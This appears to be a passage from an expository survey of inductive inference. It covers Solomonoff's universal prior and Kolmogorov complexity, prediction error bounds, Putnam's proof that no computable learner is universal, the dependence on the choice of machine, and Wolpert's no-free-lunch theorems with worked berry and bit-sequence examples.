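A universal machine can imitate any other machine when its program begins with a description of that machine and continues with the input for it. If the description takes d bits, the coin tosses produce it with probability 2^-d, and the universal machine then behaves like the described machine with random input. Summing over all machines gives a mixture, which is a weighted sum of their output probabilities. Dominance follows from this, and the regret bound and convergence follow from dominance.

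Solomonoff did not have all this in 1964. In the summary of the first part of the paper, which he reprints in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he presents four models of induction, admits that there are few rigorous results, and offers heuristic arguments that three of the models are equivalent. In one application in the second part, he takes sequences of independent draws with an unknown probability and derives Laplace's rule of succession from the lengths of descriptions, a different route from Carnap's. Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the framework a rigorous mathematical basis around 1970.

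Levin had to allow for programs that print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another. Suppose the toy machine, on an input starting with 11, printed a single 1 and then nothing more. The output would begin with 1 with probability 5/8. It would begin with 10 with probability 1/8 and with 11 with probability 1/4, which add up to only 3/8. The missing 1/4 is the probability that no second bit ever comes. Mathematicians call a function with such gaps a semimeasure.

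These programs cannot simply be left out, because no general procedure can tell which programs will stop producing output. This is one reason why nobody can compute M exactly. Levin therefore included semimeasures in the class, which allowed a program to list every member. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the probabilities so that none was missing. In the modified toy example, 11 is twice as probable as 10, so after a first 1 the rescaled probability of another 1 is 2/3. Solomonoff later proved that when a computable source generates the data, the expected total of the missing probabilities, over all time, is at most 0.69 times the number of bits in the shortest description of the source.

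### Kolmogorov complexity

The theory measures simplicity by the length of the shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x and stop. It is named after Kolmogorov, who published it in 1965, although Solomonoff had already proposed a similar measure and the American mathematician Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently.

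A sequence of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it using a loop and the number one million. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, though they look random. Most sequences have no short program. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one in a million million-bit sequences have a program more than twenty bits shorter than the sequence.

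A source has a complexity too, namely the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The usual form of the universal prior is a mixture over all the sources in Levin's class, with the weights

w(μ) = 2^-K(μ)

These weights sum to at most 1 because the theory uses programs that mark their own end. No such program is the beginning of another, so each corresponds to a separate share of the possible coin-toss sequences. The regret bound implies that a predictor with this prior loses at most K(μ) bits more than one that knew the source μ from the start, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ.

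The weights in the program form are not exactly 2^-K(μ). Lang explains that a source collects weight from all of its descriptions, so one with many long descriptions may get more weight than its shortest description suggests. Even so, the program form and the prior with weights 2^-K(μ) each give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so choosing one over the other adds at most a fixed number of bits of loss.

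Hutter argues that other weights could not do much better than the universal prior if a short program can compute them. Any source to which they give a high weight has a short description, which consists of that program and a code for the source based on those weights. The source's complexity is therefore low, so its weight under the universal prior is nearly as high. The universal prior's regret exceeds that of the other weights by at most the length of the program, plus a constant.

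Many of the theory's supporters, including Hutter, present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains its success. The proofs use only dominance, which any positive weights provide. Many other computable sources of randomness can also replace the coin tosses and produce the same priors, and a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. The objection seems right about the theorems. Any prior over infinitely many sources must also favour those early in some list, because the weights cannot sum to 1 unless they shrink towards zero. The universal prior adds a particular list, which the machine's programming language determines.

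### What the universal prior can learn

Short programs can compute the priors of Carnap's continuum (if λ is a simple number), the uniform measure, and the rule that predicts strict alternation. The universal prior gives each of them a positive weight, so its regret relative to each is at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. It learns frequencies about as well as the rule of succession does, and on a million alternating bits it avoids nearly all of the 999,990 bits that every exchangeable prior must lose. Hutter extends the argument to sources outside the class. If a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute, the universal prior still predicts almost as well as the rule of succession, because that rule is computable.

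Under the universal prior, evidence can also confirm general laws, which was impossible in Carnap's continuum. A short program outputs an endless string of ones, so the law "all bits are ones" has positive weight. As the ones accumulate, the probability that they will continue forever approaches 1. The probabilities of a zero after n ones, summed over all n, have a finite total under the universal prior, but under the rule of succession each is 1/(n + 2) and the total is infinite.

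Hutter proves that the probability of a zero after n ones is 2^-K(n), to within a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it is higher when n has a short description, so the probability does not fall smoothly as n grows. An agent with this prior assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 1,048,576, which is 2^20, than on a typical day near it. Hutter argues that this is less absurd than it sounds, since software engineers expected trouble on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. Because the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, large ones cannot be frequent.

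Carnap's methods also gave different answers when blue was split into dark blue and light blue. Hutter shows that the universal weights are roughly preserved under such changes of vocabulary. When the two colours are merged, several hypotheses become one, and their total weight matches the weight of that one hypothesis in the coarser vocabulary to within a constant factor. The constant depends on the length of the program that translates one vocabulary into the other, so only vocabularies with a simple translation are nearly equivalent.

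### Solomonoff's error bound

In 1978, Solomonoff proved how close the predictions come to the truth when a computable source μ generates the data. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the universal prior gives to a one and the probability that μ gives to it. Square the difference and add up the squares over all time. The expected value of the total is at most

½·ln(1/C)

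where C is the dominance constant, the fixed fraction of μ's probability that the universal prior gives to every sequence. With C at about 2^-K(μ), the bound comes to about 0.35·K(μ).

The proof is a version of the regret bound. If the true probability of a one is p and the agent predicts q, the agent's expected extra loss on that bit is

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This expected extra loss, in natural logarithms, is at least 2(p − q)². For example, when p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the expected extra loss is 0.0204 and 2(p − q)² is 0.02. By the chain rule, the expected extra losses add up to the expected total regret, which is at most ln(1/C) by dominance. The expected sum of the squared differences is therefore at most ln(1/C)/2, which is Solomonoff's bound.

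If the shortest program for a source is 1,000 bits long, the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 347. An error of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the agent should expect at most about 35,000 such errors, however long it predicts. After a billion bits, the average squared error per bit is below one in a million. The bound does not limit when the errors occur. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) observe that a prior this general allows no useful guarantee about the error at a particular moment, whereas for independent draws from a simple source the accuracy improves at a known rate.

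For binary sequences with a fixed pattern, the number of errors can be as large as the pattern's complexity, K(μ). Chernov and colleagues explain that no predictor can improve on this in general because each observation gives at most one bit of information about the source, so an agent may need K(μ) observations to identify the source.

The main result bounds the remaining error of an agent that has already made observations x. This error is at most 0.69 times the sum of K(μ|x) and the complexity of the number of past observations, plus a constant. Here K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ when the machine can also read x. This program is shorter when x reveals more about the source.

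Their example is a source that shows the same picture repeatedly. A 512 by 512 pixel picture, with about 16.8 million possible colours for each pixel, can have a complexity of up to 6.3 million bits. The original bound therefore allows the agent millions of errors, although anyone who has seen the picture a few times expects to see it again. Once the first picture is part of the history, a short program can describe the source as "the same again", and the new bound falls to a small constant. That single observation has raised the weight of the true source by a factor of about 2^6,300,000.

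Chernov and colleagues show that something like the extra term for the number of observations is necessary. For a source that gives every sequence a positive probability, they construct a computable history in which, at every step, the source had a good chance of producing the other bit. The universal prior comes to assign a high probability to this pattern continuing, just as the agent with the 1% weight came to expect ones from a fair coin. If the next bit still follows the source's probabilities, the prediction for it is badly wrong. A misleading past can therefore increase the remaining error, but only by an amount that grows roughly with the logarithm of its length.

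### Prior knowledge and the choice of machine

Hutter describes two ways to bring experience from outside the sequence into the universal prior. The agent can place everything it knows on an extra input tape, which shortens the descriptions of sources related to that knowledge, or put its knowledge in front of the sequence as earlier data. Solomonoff suggests changing the machine instead, by giving it short names for concepts the designer expects to be useful. In each case, the gain is how many bits shorter the description of the true source becomes.

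The gain applies only to sources that the earlier knowledge helps to describe. Solomonoff imagines a system that has answered many algebra questions, until its errors are small, and then faces questions about linguistics. Its errors will rise again. This is consistent with the bound, because a source that answers both kinds of question has a longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so the bound on total error was larger from the start.

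If a designer can write knowledge into the machine, the prior depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Suppose A and B are universal machines. Because A can run every program, there is an interpreter for it, a program that makes A imitate B. If the interpreter has c bits, any program for B becomes a program for A when the interpreter is placed in front of it. Therefore

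K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

for every sequence x, with the same c each time. An interpreter in the other direction gives the opposite inequality with a constant of its own. Solomonoff's report of 1960 had already argued that the choice of machine would make little difference to the predictions if the sequence contained enough information.

The same reasoning applies to the priors. With probability 2^-c, the coin tosses on A's input tape begin with the c-bit interpreter, and A then behaves like B with random input. A's prior therefore gives every sequence at least 2^-c times the probability that B's prior gives it, so an agent using A has at most c bits of regret relative to one using B. If the interpreter has 1,000 bits, the regret over a million observations averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation. Over the first hundred observations, a limit of 1,000 bits does not meaningfully constrain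 the regret, and Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary.

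## Why no computable learner is universal, 1963–2026

The universal prior can learn every pattern that a program can generate, but no program can compute the prior itself. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's main paper, Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method can learn every such pattern. His essay *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic*, reprinted in 1979, argues against Carnap that no numerical definition of confirmation can match what a reasonably good judge of evidence achieves without one.

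Putnam set two conditions for an inductive method and proved that no method can meet both. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) restates them for sequence prediction. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the method's probability for the correct next bit must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the method must itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

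### A sequence for every predictor

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence in which the predictor gives every bit a probability of at most 1/2, however long the sequence runs. A program can generate this sequence by calculating, before each bit, the probability that the predictor gives to a 1. If this is 1/2 or more, the program outputs a 0, and otherwise it outputs a 1.

The table applies the procedure to two predictors, Laplace's rule of succession and a mixture that puts half its weight on that rule and half on the sequence 010101….

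| Bit | Rule of succession: probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Mixture: probability of a 1 | Bit chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1 |

The procedure defeats the rule of succession with a strictly alternating sequence. The mixture can learn that sequence, but the procedure defeats it with another, 10 followed by 010101…. A designer could add this sequence too, but the procedure would then produce a third.

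The predictor's loss is at least 1 bit for each bit of the sequence, so over a million bits it does no better than the uniform measure. A predictor built for that sequence would have no loss, and the regret therefore grows without limit.

The defeating sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only the predictor's own program and a short, fixed set of instructions for choosing the less probable bit. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe and the instructions take 100, the predictor fails to learn some sequence with a complexity of at most 10,100 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg concludes that powerful computable predictors exist but must be highly complex. He adds that Gödel's incompleteness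 theorems, which restrict what any formal system can prove, limit the mathematical analysis of predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity.

Training on earlier data does not make a computable learner universal. An agent that has conditioned on some history is still a computable predictor, so starting the procedure at that point produces a continuation that the agent never learns.

### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

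One of Putnam's examples was a sequence in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted his methods to learn only laws of finite span, in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. He also pointed out that his published methods did not assume that the objects were ordered.

Strict alternation is a law of finite span, so the rule of succession fails to achieve even Carnap's narrower aim. A computable agent can achieve it by mixing predictors, one for each span k, that learn which bits tend to follow each block of k bits. Putnam's procedure still yields a sequence that defeats this agent, but that sequence cannot follow a fixed rule of finite span, because the agent would learn any such rule. Carnap's reply therefore works if the world contains only the laws he had in mind,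 and that assumption is part of the prior.

Putnam believed that scientists do better than any such formula. In his version of the hypothetico-deductive method, people propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. These rules are computable, and they eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis that someone has proposed. Sterkenburg, building on an objection that Kelly, Juhl and Glymour raised in 1994, replies that the method's success depends on the proposals. No program can generate a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis and nothing else. If Putnam's method may draw on such a stream from outside, a Bayesian agent may too, and it will learn the same patterns. Putnam's contrast between scientists and machines holds only if people invent hypotheses in a way that no program can, and Sterkenburg asks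 how anyone would know that they do.

### Enlarging the class

Putnam's argument implies that no program can list all computable predictors. If one could, another program could build a universal learner in the obvious way, by computing their mixture. This mixture would learn every computable pattern, which would contradict the theorem.

Solomonoff and Levin avoided this problem by admitting programs that may stop producing output. A program can list this larger class, but the sequence probabilities M(x) are no longer computable in the ordinary sense.

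The values of M can still be approximated from below. A computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^-p to a running total whenever a program of p bits has finished printing x. The total rises towards M(x) and never passes it, although nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. Every member of Levin's class, including M, can be approximated from below. The class therefore contains a mixture of all its members, which is impossible for the class of computable priors.

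*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses Putnam's device to show that Solomonoff's prior M is not computable. If M were computable, one could compute a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^-t, which approaches zero as t grows. This contradicts dominance, which implies that the probability M gives to the first t bits of a computable sequence stays above a fixed positive bound for every t.

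### Predictions that are computable only in the limit

To predict whether a 1 follows x, an agent needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Estimates of M(x1) and M(x) only rise as more programs are found, but estimates of their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give x a total of 0.04, of which 0.02 comes from programs that print a 1 next. The estimated probability of a 1 is 1/2. Then a program that continues x with a 0 adds 0.04 to the total, and the estimate drops to 0.02/0.08, or 1/4. Later a program that continues x with a 1 adds 0.08, and the estimate rises to 0.10/0.16, or 5/8. The estimates eventually converge, but no program can determine when they are close to their limit.

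Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare it to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They prove that M's predictions are only limit-computable and cannot be approximated from below. Solomonoff's rescaled version, in which no probability is missing, is also limit-computable. Another solution is to drop all programs that stop printing after finitely many bits, but for some universal machines the result is not even limit-computable.

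Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that no program can approximate the universal prior's predictions from below. If one could, a second program could use it to write ones until the approximation shows that the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the prior learns a constant sequence. The second program would then write a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the prior gives every one of those zeros a probability below 1/2, so it never learns the pattern. This contradicts the fact that the prior learns all computable patterns.

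Anyone who must predict by a deadline has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, no machine can carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg concludes that being computable in the limit does not make the universal prior usable in practice.

A stronger imaginary computer would not help either. A machine that could always tell whether a program will stop could calculate M's predictions, but it could also generate sequences that no ordinary program can, including one that defeats M. The same problem arises at every higher level of computability. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post, extends the idea to any prior P. The phrase "the smallest number to which P gives less than some tiny probability" is short, yet it describes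 a number that is almost impossible under P. A reader objected that nobody could use the phrase to compute the number, so it is not a description in Solomonoff's theory. The objection succeeds if all physical processes are computable.

### How much the choice of machine can change

So far, M has stood for a single prior, but each universal machine defines its own. The invariance theorem limits the regret of one such prior relative to another to the length of an interpreter between their machines, but no theorem limits that length.

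Let A be an ordinary universal machine, and let B be a machine that reads random bits. If the first thousand bits are all zeros, B runs A on the rest. Otherwise, B copies every bit after the first 1 to the output. B is universal because it can run A. But the input starts with a thousand zeros with probability only 2^-1000, so nearly all of B's prior is the uniform measure.

If an agent with B's prior sees only ones, it will predict almost exactly 1/2 for the first 990. It learns the pattern soon after the thousandth, and its regret relative to an agent with A's prior is never more than 1,000 bits. With a million zeros instead of a thousand, the agent would learn almost nothing for a million observations. A designer can therefore make a universal prior behave like the prior that never learns for as long as they like.

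The designer can also make the agent confidently wrong. Suppose B prints a million ones followed by endless zeros, unless its input begins with twenty zeros, in which case it runs A. After a million ones, an agent with this prior gives a 0 a probability above 0.999999, while an agent with a more ordinary machine expects another 1. If a 1 arrives, the first agent drops its favoured hypothesis and agrees with A's prior from then on. The invariance theorem still holds, because the agent's regret relative to A's prior is about 20 bits.

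Sterkenburg points out that the difference in average loss per bit between any two fixed machines disappears as the data grows. But if someone picks the machines after the data is fixed, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything. Agents in the real world have a finite amount of data, so they are in the second situation.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. This is reasonable for the theorems, but it doesn't give an agent a prediction for tomorrow. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine as a common reference. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, but would count the interpreters as part of their background information.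 Agreeing on a machine would make their assumptions visible and comparable, though it gives no reason to think that the machine predicts well.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over universal machines by putting a prior on them, and shows that this produces the same class of priors as using single machines. Whoever assigns the weights to the machines is therefore still choosing a prior from that class.

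The choice of machine matters more when a predictor only approximates the universal prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to be accurate on average on data from one machine's mixture, then tested on data from another's. A guarantee of the same form still holds, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter. If the complexities that the two machines assign to a source differ by at most c bits, the weights they give it can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, or about a million for c = 10. Data that are common under the second machine may be so rare under the first that errors on them barely affected the training average.

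### Neth's dilemma

Critics of the universal prior call the choice of machine arbitrary. Defenders reply that any two universal priors dominate each other, so if a computable source generates the data, their predictions will converge with probability 1. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that people can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports an argument by Neth (2023) that defenders cannot consistently give both replies, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

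The two predictors in the table, both computable, show how this can happen. Suppose the data are 010101…. The rule of succession gives the first ten bits a probability of 1/2,772, so after those bits the mixture has a weight of 2,772/2,773 on strict alternation. It gives the next 0 a probability of about 0.9998, while the rule of succession gives it 1/2. More data will not make their predictions converge. The mixture's probability that the alternation will last forever approaches 1, while the rule of succession always gives that outcome zero probability.

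Universal priors avoid such lasting disagreements because each gives positive probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, a computable prior must give some computable sequence zero probability, and two computable priors may rule out different sequences. A defender of universal priors could allow only those computable approximations that rule out the same events. These would converge, but only because they were built on the same assumption about which computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was meant to make such assumptions unnecessary.

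One could also reply that the agent's real prior is the universal one and the approximation is only how it calculates, but it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical agent. If two agents make all their predictions with the same computable procedure, they will behave identically even if their designers meant to approximate different ideal priors.

The dilemma is less serious for an agent choosing among a few known approximations. It can mix them, or any list of predictors that a program can generate, and its regret relative to each stays bounded. No program can generate the complete list of computable predictors, so the agent or its designer must decide which ones to include.

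### The universal prior as a gold standard

Solomonoff accepted that his prior was incomputable and wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as a "gold standard" for induction. Physicists and economists also use ideals that nothing real attains. Solomonoff's can be approximated by limiting the number of steps each program may run, and as the limit rises, the estimates converge to the universal prior. On this view, machine learning could progress by using more computing power to make better approximations. Leike and Hutter similarly require an ideal model to be at least computable in the limit, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it.

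Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to some universal prior. Given the method and a limit on computation, one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within the limit. Machine B, with its thousand zeros, is an example. An approximation that stops every program after a thousand steps never runs A. It finds only programs that copy their input, so it gives all sequences of the same length equal probability and always predicts 1/2. The uniform measure, which allows no learning, is in this sense an approximation to a universal prior. Any neural network also fits this description, so the description cannot explain why some networks learn well.

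Sterkenburg thinks that, as advice, the gold standard amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. The ideal was attractive because it could learn every computable pattern, which no approximation can do. The theory also does not determine which approximation predicts better over the next thousand observations. He adds that if an ideal is allowed to be incomputable, a plain mixture of all computable priors would be simpler than Levin's class and would have no missing probability.

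A defender can answer that nobody would choose machine B, and that an ordinary programming language is a more natural reference. Fixing such a language does exclude the trivial approximations. A longer search then finds real regularities, and a designer can compare two approximations by how many short programs they cover. But the universal prior's guarantees hold equally for B, so they can't justify choosing the ordinary language. One argument for choosing it is that its short programs describe patterns people often meet. Programmers developed these languages while working on practical problems, so an agent whose prior is based on one starts with some of the results of that experience.

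## The no-free-lunch theorems and the replies, 1996–2026

Putnam's argument leaves open whether some learners are better overall, since two learners that each miss some pattern may still differ in how much they get right. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learners perform equally well under one way of averaging their results.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, analysed supervised learning, in which a program studies labelled examples and then labels new cases. A target function gives each input in a finite set its label. The learner sees the labels of some inputs, called the training set, and must guess the rest. Wolpert scored only the guesses about inputs outside the training set, since a learner can get the others right from memory. He then averaged the scores over all possible target functions, weighted equally. His theorem implies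 that if there are two labels and every wrong guess counts as one error, every learner is wrong half the time on average.

An early version of the result appeared in 1992, and Cullen Schaffer published a related one in 1994 as a "conservation law". Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. The name means that a learner's gains on some targets are offset by losses on others.

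### Three inputs and eight functions

Suppose there are three kinds of berry, red, blue and black, and each kind is either edible (1) or poisonous (0), so there are eight possible target functions. A learner knows the labels for red and blue and must guess the label for black. One rule is to guess the label that red and blue share, or 1 if their labels differ. Another rule always makes the opposite guess.

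| Red, blue, black | Copying rule's guess for black | Contrary rule's guess for black |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 001 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 010 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 011 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 100 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 101 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 110 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 111 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Every rule is right for four of the eight functions. Once the learner knows the function's values for red and blue, two functions remain. They differ only on black, so either guess fits exactly one of them.

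*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a larger example, in which a learner must predict from three yes-or-no features whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. The features allow eight kinds of bowl, so there are 256 possible functions from bowls to labels. Once the learner has seen the labels for six kinds, four functions remain possible. Whatever it guesses for the other two kinds, both guesses are right under one function, exactly one is right under two functions, and both are wrong under the fourth.

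This is the uniform measure again, applied to functions instead of sequences. Writing the labels in a fixed order turns each function on three inputs into a sequence of three bits, and equal weight gives each a probability of 2^-3. The proof that nothing is learned about tomorrow's weather therefore also applies to the label of a berry that nobody has tried.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state the result for sequences. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule must include a guess for each of seven possible pasts. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. This is because, for a fixed rule, each history produces a different list of hits and misses, and there are only eight possible lists, so each occurs exactly once. All the rules therefore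 have the same distribution of scores as well as the same average.

Wolpert's full theorem also covers labels that depend partly on chance. Each input then has its own probability of label 1, and the average treats these probabilities as independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A learner that sees the same input many times can estimate that input's probability by Laplace's rule of succession, but the estimate doesn't help it predict the label of any other input.

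Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorem need not hold if errors are scored differently, and logarithmic loss is an example. Under the uniform average, an agent that gives each unseen label probability 1/2 loses 1 bit per label. An agent that gives one label probability 0.9 loses 0.15 bits if that label is correct and 3.32 bits if it is not, or 1.74 bits on average. The best agent under the uniform average is therefore the one that always gives probability 1/2 and never learns.

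### The theorem for optimisation

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a separate result about programs that search. A search program receives no training set and does not have to estimate the whole function. It chooses which input to examine next, in the light of the values it has found so far, and tries to find an input with a high value (or a low one). For any two search programs a and b, any number of steps m, and any list v of m values,

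Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over all functions f, and P(v | f, m, a) is the probability that program a finds exactly the values v in its first m steps on f. Wolpert and Macready count only steps to new inputs, so a program gains or loses nothing by revisiting old ones. If performance depends only on the values found, its average over all functions is the same for every program. A program that climbs towards higher values does no better at finding a maximum than one that descends, or one that picks inputs at random. A second theorem in the paper covers functions that change during the search.

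The berries also illustrate this theorem. Someone looking for an edible kind tests one kind at a time. They find one on the first test for four of the eight functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for the remaining one. These counts are the same for every order of testing, even if the person chooses each kind after seeing the previous result.

The two theorems need different assumptions. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Martin Sewell's website, collects later work by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint, who showed that the search theorem holds exactly when rearranging the inputs leaves the probability of every function unchanged. Carnap's equal weight for each count satisfies this condition, called exchangeability. If the number of edible kinds is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, no order of testing is better than another, yet the copying rule is right about the third kind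 two times in three. An agent with such a prior can learn how common edible berries are, but not which kind to try next.

### What follows from an equal average

If one learner does better than another on average, some targets must be more probable than others. This does not make all learners equally good in practice, as Wolpert said in the 1996 paper, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and says that the theorems are not an argument for it.

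He explains performance as an inner product, the sum over all targets of the learner's score on each target times that target's probability. The learner determines the scores and the world determines the probabilities, so a learner does well if its high scores fall on probable targets. The next table shows this sum for the two berry rules under four sets of probabilities.

| Weights on the eight functions | Copying rule right | Contrary rule right |
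|---|---|---|
| Equal for all eight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal for each number of edible kinds | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Half spread evenly, half shared by 000, 111, 010 and 101 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Equal for the six functions with both labels | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. A scientist holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Another scientist uses "anti-cross-validation" and picks the one that makes the most errors. If the list of candidates is fixed, each procedure as a whole is a rule that turns data into predictions, so the theorem covers both and they do equally well on average. Wolpert does not expect anyone to prefer anti-cross-validation. He concludes that scientists share a prior that favours cross-validation, and says that nobody has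 managed to write it down.

Many people have replied that real-world targets are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert accepts this but answers that non-uniformity alone favours no particular learner, since some non-uniform priors favour a learner that does the opposite. He also proves that, averaged over all possible priors, every algorithm does equally well. On this basis he argued in 1996 that the uniform prior is the average case rather than an unusual one.

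Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging over priors raises the same question as the original average. The algebra supports them, because a mixture of priors is itself a prior. An even mixture of all priors on the eight functions gives each function a weight of 1/8 by symmetry, so the theorem about priors is the original theorem in another form. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that Wolpert's critics accepted a burden of proof that was his. The critics tried to show that the world is regular, when they could have asked him to justify a uniform distribution over possible worlds, or any distribution at all.

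Wolpert made a safer claim in 1992, one that doesn't depend on averaging over all possible problems. He wrote only that nobody can rule out a patternless universe in advance, so nobody can work out by pure reasoning how to generalise. Hume made the same point when he argued that a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction.

### The uniform average as an assumption

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, averages over all distributions to avoid assumptions about the data, then remarks that in Bayesian terms this average is a uniform prior. Rathmanner and Hutter objected in 2011 that a uniform prior is a strong assumption, because almost every target function it allows is patternless. A target function is a list of labels, and most long lists of labels have no short description.

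The objection is older than the theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace it to George Boole, who noted in 1854 that a uniform prior for the balls in a bag rules out learning from past draws. They also cite a 1995 analysis by R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, who called the uniform distribution the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible." The philosopher Gerhard Schurz added in 2017 that someone who holds this prior is certain in advance that an infinite sequence will follow no computable rule. He considers such a person strongly biased, though the prior may look cautious.

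In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed replacing the uniform average with the universal prior, under which some learners do better than others. The third row of the table uses a small version of this prior, with weights from the toy machine whose three instructions copy, repeat or alternate bits. Under these weights, the rule "black has the same label as red" is right three times in four.

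Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter only assume a different prior, one that favours short programs, and that their result is consistent with his theorem. He is right that they did not refute the theorem, and their result gives no reason to believe that short programs are more likely to describe nature. Legg and Hutter, and later Bill Hibbard, extended the dispute to agents that act.

But the theorem also strengthens the case for preparing for patterns. If there are none, an agent that prepares for them loses a few bits under logarithmic loss, but it makes no more errors than any other agent, because every learner is then wrong half the time. If loss is measured in errors, an agent that assigns a 99% probability to a patternless world should therefore choose its learner entirely for the other 1%. This argument doesn't show which patterns to prepare for. In the last row of the table,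 there is something to learn, but the agent that expects black to resemble red and blue does worse than one that guesses by tossing a coin.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply differently, leaving the choice of prior to the user. The theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, but many standard algorithms also need a model that specifies what kinds of pattern to consider. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, cannot run without a prior. The theorems apply to such an algorithm only after someone has supplied the model, and it is fair to judge the algorithm itself by how well it uses whatever model it gets.

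Their main example is empirical risk minimisation. The user supplies a finite set F of classifiers, which are candidate rules for labelling inputs, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest errors on n training examples. If the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, the expected error rate of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best one in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019. The guarantee holds for every source. An algorithm that picks the classifier with the most training errors gets the mirror image, an expected error rate within 0.019 of the worst in F. Relative to the same model, then, the first algorithm has a justification that the second lacks, and a similar bound separates cross-validation from anti-cross-validation.

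This seems to conflict with the result that both algorithms do equally well on average, and Wolpert suspects that the problem lies in the bounds. He points out that they hold the target fixed and average over training sets, whereas a real learner knows its training set but not the target. Many of the bounds also count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that including those inputs often makes a negligible difference. With forty yes-or-no features there are about a trillion possible inputs, and if all are equally likely, including 10,000 training examples changes the expected error rate by less than one in ten million.

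They argue that both results are correct. Under the uniform average, the first algorithm must come close to the best classifier in F, the second must come close to the worst, and both must have an error rate of 1/2. This is possible only if the best and worst classifiers are about as good as coin tosses. So the uniform average makes every model useless, however the user chooses it, and how an algorithm uses the model therefore makes no difference.

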